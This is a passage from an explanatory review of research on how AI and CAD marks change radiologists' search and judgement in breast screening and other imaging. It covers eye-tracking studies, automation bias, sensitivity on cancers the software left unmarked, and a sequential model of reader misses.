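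For the same reason, an improvement in the AI's average accuracy can add very little to the combined sensitivity. If the first AI stopped missing easy cancers altogether, its standalone sensitivity would rise from 88.4% to 90%, but the combined sensitivity would rise only from 93.9% to 94.0%, because the reader was already finding nearly all of those cancers. If the same standalone gain came only from hard cancers, the combined sensitivity would rise to 94.9%. Strigini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a second model, in which the software's output also influences the reader.

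Evidence from pairs of human readers suggests that overall performance poorly predicts which readers will complement each other. Gommers sorted readers by how many cancers they detected and how many cases they flagged, then compared pairs of similar readers, pairs of opposites and random pairs in about 3.6 million screens. No pairing strategy differed significantly from random pairing in cancers detected or cases flagged. In a larger simulation with the statistical model, pairing readers with similar sensitivity lowered the pairs' sensitivity, but pairing opposites produced no significant gain over random pairing.

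The simulation could not have revealed a benefit from complementary skills, however, because the model gives each mammogram one level of difficulty for all readers. It cannot represent a reader who is good at calcifications but poor at masses working with one who has the opposite strengths. Gommers suggests that pairing readers by the types of lesion they detect best might work better than pairing them by overall performance. An earlier laboratory study by Brennan's team, which Gommers describes, provides some evidence that the choice of partner matters. The best way of dividing 12 radiologists into pairs gave better accuracy than single reading, while the worst gave no significant gain in sensitivity. The study did not identify why some pairings worked better than others.

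The same approach could help a screening service choose an AI. The service would need the AI's results on the cancers its own readers had missed, broken down by lesion type and breast density, along with the AI's false marks. Gommers also proposes adjusting the AI's cut-off to suit the reader it is paired with. With a lower cut-off, the AI would mark more of the hard cancers but also more harmless features, and its remaining misses might be no less similar to the reader's.

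There may be a limit to how much the lesions AI misses can differ from those readers miss. Early CAD searched for features that people had defined in advance, whereas deep learning finds its own patterns and so could pick up signs that radiologists don't use. But if radiologists detected most of the cancers in its training images, it will have learned mainly from the kinds of cancer that readers already find. A different AI also wouldn't help with cancers that leave no sign on a mammogram. Gommers attributes those misses to screening intervals that are too long or to the use of mammography alone.

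## How AI marks reduce search of unmarked regions

A reader and an AI working separately miss some of the same lesions because those lesions are hard to see. If the reader can see the AI's marks, the marks also affect where the reader looks and for how long, so a lesion the AI left unmarked may get less attention than it would have without the AI.

### From a mark to a missed lesion

In the earlier example, the AI marked harmless calcium in a woman's right breast and left the faint cancer in her left breast unmarked. Suppose the reader opens the images with the marks showing. The circle around the calcium stands out on the grey image, so the reader looks there early. The reader spends several seconds enlarging the spot, comparing it with the second view of the same breast and deciding that it is harmless. After closely examining the only marked spot, the reader feels that the images have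 been searched, so the reader gives the left breast a quick look and moves on to the next woman.

That feeling is a poor guide to what the reader has looked at. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes research showing that people remember poorly where they have searched. They often look at the same items repeatedly before finding a simple target. After viewing a scene for three seconds, people asked to mark where their eyes had rested did no better than when they guessed. Klein's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Mitigating Search Errors in 3D Volumetric Images*, similarly reports that observers viewing scans made up of many slices examined too little of the scan and overestimated how much they had examined.

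Readers have no signal that their search is complete, so they stop when looking further seems unlikely to reveal anything more. Finding one abnormality can make them stop sooner. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, which Klein describes as a higher chance of missing further signs of cancer after detecting the first. An AI mark might have a similar effect even when it is false, because the reader has still dealt with what looked like the main problem in the case.

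A reader who trusts the software may also stop searching early when an image has no marks, because they expect to find little.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI leaves 10 of the 100 cancers in the earlier example unmarked. Independent detection predicts that the reader will find 8 of those 10, because a reader working alone notices nine out of ten cancers and recalls eight out of every nine noticed. If the AI output draws so much attention elsewhere that the reader notices only seven of the 10, but still recalls eight out of every nine noticed, the reader will find about 6.

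The reader's miss rate on unmarked cancers has risen from 20% to about 38%, although those cancers are no harder to see. The reader and the AI now both miss about 4 of the 100 cancers instead of 2, because the AI's failure to mark a cancer makes the reader more likely to miss it. Counting the cancers detected by either the reader or the AI doesn't show this loss, because the count uses readings made without AI.

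Searching unmarked regions less does not reduce detection of the 90 cancers that the AI marked, and the marks may help the reader find more of them. Average sensitivity can therefore rise while sensitivity to unmarked cancers falls.

### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker is a camera that measures, many times a second, which point on the screen a person is looking at. The eyes move across an image in jumps, with brief rests between them called fixations. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so someone looking for a tiny speck has to fixate close to it.

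Researchers use the fixations to calculate fixation coverage, the share of the image or organ within a set distance of the points where the eyes rested. In mammography, for example, they can draw a circle around each fixation and measure how much of the breast falls inside at least one circle. Coverage depends heavily on the size of the circle and on the screen, so figures from different experiments aren't comparable.

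Eye tracking also gives a way to sort misses. Klein traces the scheme to an early study by Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody, published in 1978. It has three classes:

- In a search error, the reader never fixates the lesion.
- In a recognition error, the reader fixates it briefly and does not report it.
- In a decision error, the reader fixates it for longer and still does not report it.

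Search errors and most recognition errors are failures to notice a lesion, while decision errors are failures to judge it correctly. The cutoff between brief and long looks is a convention. Klein gives 500 milliseconds, while some later researchers use one second.

Sorting misses into search, recognition and decision errors could in principle show how an AI's miss leads to a reader's miss. If readers search unmarked regions less, they should make more search errors on unmarked lesions, and perhaps more recognition errors because they look at those regions more briefly. If they look just as carefully but take the absence of a mark as evidence that a lesion is harmless, the additional misses should be decision errors. The sorting is rough, however, because a reader can stare at a lesion without registering it, or notice one in peripheral vision without fixating it.

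### Marks and search in the laboratory

*When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) reports an early eye-tracking test of this mechanism. In the test, 47 people with no medical training looked for a target hidden in visual noise. For some of them, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, which resembled targets.

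In the first experiment, the marks mainly showed where a target might be. Observers detected targets better overall with the marks, but they missed unmarked targets more often than equivalent targets in sessions without CAD. In the second experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was. They had no overall benefit, and observers missed unmarked targets about as often as they did without CAD. In both experiments, observers looked at a smaller share of the search area when they had CAD.

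The first experiment is consistent with every step of the mechanism. The second complicates it, because observers searched less but did not miss measurably more unmarked targets. Neither result transfers directly to a clinic, because the observers were untrained people searching for an artificial target. They had no established routine for working through an image, whereas a screening radiologist may have read a hundred thousand mammograms.

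### Twelve radiologists with and without AI

In an experiment from Gommers's thesis, also published as *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), twelve Dutch screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience read mammograms from 150 women, 75 of whom had cancer. Each radiologist read all the cases twice, first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with current AI software.

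The radiologists used Transpara, commercial software that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. When a radiologist opened a case in the second session, the screen immediately showed a risk category based on the highest score. The marks and their scores appeared only when the radiologist clicked a button. To measure coverage, the researchers drew circles with a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle around each fixation. They counted a miss as a recognition error if the radiologist fixated the cancer for up to one second, and as a decision error if the radiologist fixated it for longer.

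| | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Time until the eyes first reached the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |
| Reading time per case | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| Cancers missed, out of 900 readings | 165 | 115 | No |
| Search errors, share of misses | 12.7% | 8.7% | No |
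| Recognition errors, share of misses | 30.1% | 20.5% | No |
| Decision errors, share of misses | 57.2% | 70.8% | No |

Coverage fell for 10 of the 12 radiologists. They spent about as long on each case as before, but more of that time on the cancer and less on the rest of the breast. With the AI, their average reading time fell from 25.1 to 20.1 seconds on cases it classed as low risk and rose from 36.7 to 47.2 seconds on those in the second-highest risk category. A low-risk classification can therefore shorten a search even without any mark on the image.

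Gommers and colleagues also split the second session at the moment the radiologist switched on the marks. Coverage fell from 7.5% before the click to 4.7% after it. The marks may have concentrated attention, but people working without AI also tend to look widely at first and then return to a few places. The experiment had no matching split for unaided reading, so it can't show how much of the drop the marks caused. Radiologists usually had several seconds to find a cancer before any mark appeared, which may also explain why their eyes reached the cancers no sooner with AI.

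Decision errors rose from 57% to 71% of misses with AI, but their number fell because there were fewer misses overall. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives roughly 94 decision errors without AI and 81 with it. Recognition errors fell from about 50 to 24, and search errors from about 21 to 10. Failures to notice a cancer therefore fell most, as one would hope from software that marks cancers. None of the changes in the shares was large enough to rule out chance.

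### Efficient search or exposure to AI misses

Gommers and colleagues see the lower coverage mainly as a sign of efficiency. Most of a mammogram is normal tissue, and searching it reveals no cancer. Experienced radiologists generally cover less of an image than beginners and are more accurate. If the AI directs readers to the relevant regions, lower coverage may just mean that they waste less effort.

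The results for individual radiologists partly fit this view. Without AI, the radiologist with the widest coverage (18.1%) found 57 of the 75 cancers, while the one with the narrowest (7.0%) found 61.

In *Greater benefits of deep learning-based computer-aided detection systems for finding small signals*, Klein, Karmakar and colleagues (2024) asked 16 students to search simulated three-dimensional breast images for either a speck of calcium 0.3 mm across or a mass of about 7 mm. Each image had 64 slices, too many to inspect each one thoroughly. Software marks improved detection of the speck, and the students whose eyes had explored the least gained the most. The marks directed them to places they would otherwise have skipped.

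This compensation works only where there is a mark. A student who relies on the marks to find specks is no better at finding one the software has missed, and may be worse after searching less. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger for radiologists, whose lower coverage could raise the risk of missing cancers the AI doesn't detect.

Wider coverage goes with better detection in some tasks. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, a review of eye-tracking research in radiology, describes two ways of searching a chest CT scan for nodules. "Scanners" look across a whole slice before moving to the next. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one quarter of the lung and scroll quickly through the slices before moving to another quarter. Drillers covered more of the lung and found more nodules, but they also tended to have more experience with chest CT, so skill may explain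 part of the difference.

The Dutch experiment could hardly have detected harm from searching unmarked regions less, because the AI missed so few cancers. The software classed none of the 75 cancer cases as low risk and put 59 of them in its highest category. A few cancers may still have gone unmarked in cases where the AI scored another region highly, but a reader who looked only at the marks would have seen nearly every cancer. The same reader would miss more cancers in routine screening, where some get a low score.

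Half of the women in the experiment had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The radiologists knew that the set contained extra cancers, but not how many. Jeremy Wolfe noted this enrichment in an editorial on the experiment, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), and called for tests at realistic prevalence because the frequency of disease affects how people search. Klein's thesis cites evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare, apparently because they stop searching sooner. Radiologists in ordinary screening may therefore search less even without AI marks. It isn't clear whether marks would shorten their search further or have less effect because it is already short.

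### Chest images and the colon

AI marks don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested three radiologists on 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The marks were boxes that the researchers placed themselves to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. They told the radiologists to expect that performance and displayed the boxes from the start of each reading.

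The gaze analysis covered the 96 images with a correctly marked lesion. With boxes, readers reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at it 1.3 seconds longer, which agrees with the first two steps of the mechanism. But they also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this pattern as finding fast and verifying thoroughly. The readers seem to have used some of the time they saved to check the rest of the lungs, perhaps because they knew that the boxes would miss one lesion in five.

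The order of the sessions could also explain part of the difference in each experiment. The Dutch radiologists read without AI first, while the chest radiologists read with boxes first. Both groups had lower coverage in their second session, possibly because they were more familiar with the images or the task. This could make AI appear to narrow search among the Dutch radiologists and widen it among the chest radiologists. Familiarity probably does not explain the whole difference for the Dutch group, whose reading time did not fall in the second session. Randomly assigning the order would have separated the effect of AI from the effect of order.

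A video of the colon limits a reader's time more strictly. In CT colonography, software turns a CT scan into a three-dimensional view of the inside of the colon, which the reader can watch as a video that moves along its length. Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance*, recorded 15 such videos, each containing one polyp, and made two versions of each, one with a CAD mark and one without. Forty-two readers watched them, 17 experienced and 25 inexperienced.

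When a polyp was marked, readers' eyes fixed on it after a median of 0.48 seconds instead of 0.58, and they correctly identified 87% of polyps instead of 74%. Inexperienced readers also looked at marked polyps for longer. A reader who spends extra time at a mark on a mammogram can make up for it by reading for longer, but in a recorded flight through the bowel, the wall keeps moving past. Steve Halligan, one of the researchers, told AuntMinnieEurope in *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) that once a polyp has moved off the screen, the chance to see it has gone. Looking longer at a mark therefore leaves less time to look at the rest of the wall.

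Helbren and colleagues warned that readers might neglect the unmarked surface and asked whether a marked polyp could cause them to miss an unmarked one on screen at the same time. They could not test this because each of their videos contained only one polyp. Halligan saw the results as a reason to stay vigilant when using CAD rather than to avoid it. He also suggested that experienced readers may be less easily distracted because they know the software misses polyps and so keep scanning the whole surface.

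Experience made a difference on chest X-rays too. Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, tracked six trainees and six expert chest radiologists as they read 50 images before, with and after AI assistance. The researchers divided each image into a grid of 49 squares and compared the order in which readers looked at them. The trainees followed a much less consistent order with AI and remained less consistent when they later read without it. The experts' order did not change significantly. An irregular order makes it easier to skip a region without realising it, though a reader can still cover the whole image.

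### Why coverage alone cannot settle the question

The Dutch radiologists' fixation circles covered only about a tenth of the breast, yet without AI they recalled 82% of the women with cancer, so they must have seen some of what lay outside the circles. Peripheral vision picks up a large mass from some distance, and the reader may then look straight at it. A speck of calcium has to be much closer to the centre of gaze to be noticed. A circle of fixed size will therefore understate how well a reader has searched for masses and may overstate how well they have searched for calcium. Klein and colleagues allowed for this by measuring how far from the centre of gaze each student could detect each type of lesion.

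Coverage also doesn't show whether the skipped tissue was normal or contained an unmarked cancer. A fall from 11.1% to 9.5% of the breast has no effect on sensitivity if all the skipped tissue is normal, but it could lower sensitivity if the skipped areas include places where the AI tends to miss cancers.

Changes in coverage did not consistently match changes in detection among the Dutch radiologists. The one whose coverage fell most, from 16.3% to 11.1%, found 10 more cancers with AI. Another, whose coverage fell from 8.9% to 6.4%, found 6 fewer. There were too few readers to rule out a link, but these cases show that a drop in coverage is not enough to predict whether a radiologist will find more or fewer cancers.

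A reader can also cover more of the lung with AI and still miss more lesions. On correctly marked images, one of Matsumoto's three radiologists covered a median of 47% of the lung without boxes and 53% with them. But on 12 other X-rays that showed a lesion and had no boxes, the same radiologist was correct on 8 without AI and on only 2 in the session with boxes. The other two radiologists did slightly better on those 12 images in the session with boxes. The radiologist who did worse was the fastest reader of the three and agreed with the simulated AI in about 95% of all cases. Either a shorter search or too much trust in the missing box could have caused the additional misses, and average coverage on marked images measures neither.

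Measuring gaze on images where the AI has missed a cancer is more informative. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found that mammography readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on such images with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). The lower rate could mean that readers searched less, or that they rested their eyes longer on fewer places. To find out whether this change in gaze leads them to miss more cancers, researchers have to count how many of these unmarked cancers the same readers recall with and without AI.

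## How often readers miss unmarked cancers with and without AI

Even without seeing an AI's output, readers would recall fewer of the cancers it leaves unmarked than of those it marks, because cancers that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for readers too. To isolate the AI's influence, researchers have to compare how often readers recall the same unmarked cancers with and without the AI output in view. The cancers are equally hard in both readings, so any difference must come from the AI, chance, differences between the readers, or the order of the readings.

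*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) is an early comparison of readers with and without CAD. Readers with CAD recalled 81% of the cancers it had marked correctly but only 21% of those in images without any marks. Other readers, who saw the same images without CAD, recalled 90% and 46%. This gap of 44 percentage points existed without any output to follow, so the 60-point gap with CAD does not by itself show that readers simply followed the software.

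### A test set full of CAD misses

The experiment followed a British trial in which 50 readers each read 180 cases with and without the R2 ImageChecker, a CAD product of the time. The trial found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity. CAD had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show what readers do when CAD misses a cancer. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and chose the cancers so that CAD had missed 20. Nine of these were in images with no marks, and 11 were in images marked only in the wrong places.

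Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with CAD. The researchers told them to study the films as usual and then look at a paper print showing the marks. Nobody told them that CAD would miss two thirds of the cancers this time, compared with about a third before. On average they recalled 52% of the women with cancer, whereas readers using CAD in the trial had recalled 76%. Hard cases or misleading output could have caused the drop, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same films without CAD. Those readers recalled 68%.

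| Type of case | Number | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD | Ratio of odds, without CAD to with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no marks on the image | 9 | 46% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 11 | 66% | 53% | 1.7 |
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 90% | 81% | 2.1 |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 12% | 6% | 2.1 |
| No cancer, one or more marks | 12 | 13% | 8% | 1.7 |

The differences were statistically significant for both kinds of missed cancer and for healthy women whose images had no marks. Readers' performance fell most on cancers in images with no marks, which fits the idea that an image with no marks reassures readers more than one with a false mark. A false mark may keep the reader looking at the case for longer.

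Some of the 30 cancers may have been impossible to see. Six of the most experienced readers from the group without CAD re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was, and rated how hard it was to detect. From these ratings, Alberdi and colleagues identified six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. Four were in images with no marks and two were in images with marks elsewhere. Excluding these six cancers, readers made the correct decision on 54% of the cancers in images with no marks without CAD and 33% with it. For cancers in images with marks elsewhere, the figures were 67% and 55%. Both differences were still significant, but only five cancers remained in the group with no marks.

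Based on the published percentages, readers without CAD recalled about 36% of the women with the four unmarked and supposedly invisible cancers, while readers with CAD recalled about 6%. A few readers may have noticed a faint sign that the reviewers couldn't find, and others may have recalled the woman for something harmless elsewhere in the breast. Some of the apparent advantage of reading without CAD may therefore not come from seeing the cancer.

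### A more cautious group of readers

Readers with CAD recalled fewer women of every type, including women whose cancers CAD had marked correctly. The table's last column, calculated from the two before it, compares the odds of recall (the number of women recalled for each one not recalled). Odds make it easier to compare a change near 50% with one near 0% or 100%. In most rows, the odds were about twice as high without CAD.

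We would expect this pattern if the 20 readers with CAD were simply more reluctant to recall anyone. Halving the odds of recall would lower the rate for the five visible unmarked cancers from 54% to 37%, not far from the 33% that readers with CAD achieved. For all nine unmarked cancers, it would lower the rate from 46% to 30%, while the actual figure was 21%. By this rough calculation, the missing marks account for a loss of 4 to 9 percentage points, and general caution accounts for the rest.

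The design cannot rule this out. The researchers planned the second reading only after seeing the results of the first, so they couldn't assign readers at random. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. CAD might also have made readers more cautious, for example if many blank prints made the whole batch look healthy. That would not easily explain why they recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, although this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

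CAD also missed far more cancers than it would in practice. The overall drop in sensitivity, from 68% to 52%, is a poor guide to what would happen in a screening service because it depends on the artificial mix of cases. The loss on each unmarked cancer depends less on the mix and more on how much readers trust the software. Readers seem to have kept that trust. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of these ten thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found the marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

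### The same readers with and without CAD

Each reader in the original trial saw every case both with and without CAD, in random order and at least a week apart, which avoids the problem of comparing different groups. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) analysed the paper forms on which those readers had drawn every feature they thought worth noting and rated its suspicion from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. An expert had outlined 82 areas where these cancers showed, and CAD had correctly marked 48 of those areas.

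| Change when readers used CAD | Noted the area | Rated it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 48 correctly marked areas | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| 34 other areas | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| All 82 areas | −1.0 points | −0.4 points |

The changes in the first two rows were statistically significant, but those in the last row were not. CAD helped readers with the areas it marked and hindered them with the areas it left unmarked, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A trial that reports only average sensitivity can therefore show no effect even when the marks influence many decisions.

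A loss of about 4 points is much smaller than the 25 points in the 2004 experiment, but it comes from a fairer comparison. It is also close to what remained of the 25 points after the rough allowance for caution. It may understate the effect on a cancer that CAD misses completely, because a cancer often shows in both views of the breast, and some of the 34 areas may belong to cancers that CAD marked in the other view.

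The forms also show that in about 13.5% of the recalls for these 45 cancers, the reader had picked out something other than the cancer as most suspicious. This happened 196 times with CAD and 196 times without it, so it doesn't explain the loss on unmarked areas. Sensitivity counted by case includes these recalls, so it partly reflects luck.

### Stronger and weaker readers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used the same trial to test whether CAD affects strong and weak readers differently. They measured each reader's skill without CAD as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so someone who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They then fitted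 regression models to estimate the chance of recall for each combination of skill and difficulty, with and without CAD.

For the 44 weaker readers, CAD raised sensitivity to the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six strongest readers, it lowered sensitivity to the 15 most difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). CAD had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, so the strongest readers' sensitivity seems to have fallen most on cancers the software usually failed to mark.

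The second finding is fragile. Without CAD, the six strongest readers recalled 36 of 89 difficult cancers, or 40%, while the others recalled 29%. With CAD, the six recalled about 26%, close to the others' 29% without it. People who come top in one test have usually been partly lucky and tend to do less well the next time, whatever tools they use. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have affected their results much, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the correlation narrowly missed significance. The researchers also chose the cutoffs for skill and difficulty after seeing where CAD appeared to help and harm, which tends to exaggerate differences between groups.

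The 2008 analysis reduced the effect of luck by averaging each reader's skill over both conditions, and it still found signs of harm among the best 10% to 20% of readers. But this harm appeared on cancers that CAD had marked correctly, so a missing mark can't have caused it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that marks may distract strong readers. They also suggest that readers who see many false marks may come to find a doubtful feature less suspicious when it is marked.

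Povyakalo and colleagues repeated their check separately for cancers that CAD had marked correctly and those it had not, and found no significant effect in either group. Of these mammography studies, this one comes closest to finding no loss on unmarked cancers. The evidence for no loss is weak, because only 15 cancers lacked a correct mark and the 2008 analysis found a small loss in the same readings. Some other results also show no measurable loss, including the second laboratory experiment by Drew's team and the readings of two of Matsumoto's three radiologists, but those tests were also small or used untrained observers.

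### Ten screening readers with current AI

The eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues made the same comparison using deep-learning software. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit's software, which marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers and correctly marked the other 26. Of the 20 women without cancer, 14 had false marks and 6 had none.

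For the 14 cancers the AI did not mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% in the first round, without AI, to 39% in the second, with AI. A typical reader thus recalled 10 of these cancers without AI and only 5 or 6 with it. The same people read the same cancers in both rounds, so the drop can't be explained by differences in case difficulty or between groups of readers.

The order of the rounds could explain some of it, because the round with AI always came second. Having seen the images before is more likely to help readers find a cancer than to make them miss it, but readers may also have become less willing to recall women by the second round. The results for healthy women suggest that they did. Among those whose images had false AI marks, readers recalled about 79% in the first round and 61% in the second (specificity rose from 21% to 39%).

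Readers were therefore less willing to recall these women, even though the AI had marked something in all their images. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images had three false marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers picked out a region for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the others, or those readers may have grown more cautious after the first round.

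Readers who recall 79% of a group of healthy women are flagging almost anything unusual, even if the researchers chose difficult cases. Such readers will also recall some women with cancer without recognising the cancer, so 71% may overstate what they could find unaided. If the loss occurred because readers were stricter in general, they should also have recalled fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, unless the marks made up for it.

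Several other features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to routine screening. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, nearly a quarter of the cases were cancers that the AI had missed, and the readers had little experience working with AI. Readers who have used a product for years might know its weaknesses better or trust it more. In an editorial accompanying the full paper, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced readers who are used to good AI performance might not notice if that performance changed after a software update.

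### Not seen, or seen and dismissed

Readers may miss unmarked cancers because they search less or because they take a missing mark as reassurance, and these causes need different remedies. Telling readers to search the whole image won't help someone who has already found the lesion and decided it is harmless. For this reason, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues warn in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* that calling such errors "over-reliance" can hide several causes and lead to training that addresses only some of them.

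Taib and colleagues lean towards reduced search as the explanation, citing a drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers that the AI missed. In healthy women with false marks, each fixation became slightly shorter, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, according to the researchers' abstract. AuntMinnie attributes this change to the missed cancers, apparently by mistake. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, goes further than Taib and colleagues and writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism".

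The change in gaze looks too small to explain the fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. The fixation rate fell by about 6%. If readers had lost cancers in the same proportion, sensitivity would have fallen only to about 66%. In a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation. That fixation might have landed on the cancer, but an average over the whole case can't show whether it would have. A reader could also keep the same fixation rate and never look at the part of the breast with the cancer.

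The rate is also hard to interpret. At about half a second each, 0.47 fixations per second take up only a quarter of the reading time. The count must therefore leave out much of the time readers spent looking, or cover only part of what they had in front of them.

In the British trial, readers using AI noted unmarked cancers on their forms less often, and this drop was at least as large as the drop in suspicious ratings. This partly supports the idea that readers failed to notice the cancers. If they had found the cancers and judged them harmless, they might have noted them as often as before but rated them less suspicious. But a reader who dismisses a feature at once may never write it down, so the forms can't fully separate the two explanations either.

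Other results from the trial point towards dismissal. Readers who were unsure whether to recall a healthy woman when reading without CAD tended to move closer to a clear "no recall" with it. Alberdi and colleagues think the absence of marks may have reassured them. Random variation could explain part of this shift, since readers changed their decision about the same case between the two conditions about 28% of the time.

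It is also reasonable for readers to find a blank image, one with no CAD marks, reassuring. In each set of 60 cases from the trial, CAD left one or two of about 20 cancer cases blank, compared with 6 to 11 of about 40 healthy ones. Blank images were therefore roughly three times as common among healthy women as among women with cancer, and a reader who had learned this would be right to be less suspicious of them. In the later set of 60, they were only twice as common among healthy women, so the same habit would have reassured readers too much. Readers could have missed cancers for this reason even if they searched as thoroughly as before.

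More direct evidence comes from readers who saw the AI's advice only after finishing their own reading. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, Pesapane's team had six radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists abandoned a correct first reading for the wrong advice in 61 of 180 readings (34%). When they saw the wrong advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 (36%). Radiologists who changed a correct reading had already searched the images, so the AI must have changed their judgement.

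The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch's team in which wrong advice also had a large effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and each image came with a rating they believed an AI had produced. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the supplied rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

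In both experiments, less experienced readers were more easily misled, whereas Povyakalo and colleagues found the most harm among the strongest readers. These results may not conflict, because years of experience and measured skill are not the same. The errors differ too, since a wrong recommendation openly contradicts the reader, while a missing mark leaves the reader to infer the software's assessment. Wrong advice can push readers towards false alarms as well as missed cancers. These experiments show that AI can change readers' judgements on a large scale after they have looked at the images, but not how often it does so for an unmarked cancer.

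Dismissal seems better able than reduced search to explain a loss as large as the one Taib and colleagues found, mainly because the measured change in gaze was so small. The case for dismissal is still indirect, and both could affect the same reader in the same session.

### Gaze on the lesion itself

To tell whether AI reduces a reader's search or changes their judgment, researchers need to know whether the reader looked at each unmarked cancer, and for how long. The most useful cases are those in which a reader recalled the woman without AI but cleared her with it. If the reader looked at the cancer without AI but not with it, reduced search is the likely cause. If they looked at it for just as long both times, they probably saw it and judged it differently. Matsumoto and colleagues have measured how soon readers look at a lesion and for how long, but only on chest images where the lesion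 was correctly marked.

The experiment by Taib and colleagues may already contain enough cases for a first test. Ten readers each read 14 cancers that the AI had left unmarked, once with AI and once without, which gives 140 pairs of readings. If the medians are close to the averages, readers missed the cancer in about 40 of the 140 readings without AI and about 85 of the 140 with it, so there are roughly 45 additional misses to classify.

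A reader can look at a lesion without noticing it, so a new experiment could ask readers to mark every feature they considered, including those they judged harmless, before they decide whether to recall the patient. It would also need to randomise the order of the readings with and without AI.

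## How much each cause contributes to the shortfall

Taib and colleagues measured a 32-percentage-point loss in sensitivity on cancers the AI had left unmarked. If an AI missed a third of all cancers, a loss of that size would lower a service's overall sensitivity by about 11 points. If it missed one cancer in twenty, the drop would be less than 2 points. The shortfall also depends on how often readers ignore a correct mark and on how many cancers are hard for both reader and AI, so estimating each cause's share requires data that cover both marked and unmarked cancers.

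### The sequential model

Strigini and colleagues provide a suitable equation in the second of their two models. They doubted that readers always search separately from the software, as their "parallel detection" model requires, even when told to. The second model, which they call "sequential", assumes only that the software processes the images before the reader decides, so the marks may influence any part of the reading:

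P(reader misses) = P(AI marks) × P(reader misses, given a mark) + P(AI misses) × P(reader misses, given no mark)

P is the probability of an event for a randomly chosen cancer, and "no mark" means no mark on the cancer itself. The equation is the earlier one for aided sensitivity, rewritten in terms of misses.

P(AI marks) and P(AI misses) describe the software alone, while the two conditional miss rates describe a reader who can see its output. Researchers can't estimate those miss rates from an archive of unaided readings, even if they later run the AI on the old images, because the original readers had no marks to react to.

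In the 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, one group of readers saw 30 cancers with CAD and another group saw them without it. Readers without CAD missed 10% of the cancers CAD had marked and 43% of the others. Putting these rates into the model gives a miss rate of 32%, the same as the unaided rate, because the calculation only splits the cancers into two groups and adds them back together. Readers with CAD missed 19% of the marked cancers and 61% of the others, or 47% overall.

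Rates measured without the software can be wrong for aided reading, even if readers ignore the marks. Strigini and colleagues imagine readers who distrust the software so much that its marks make no difference to them. These readers may still miss more cancers than they would without the software, because the display distracts them.

### Dividing the shortfall into three parts

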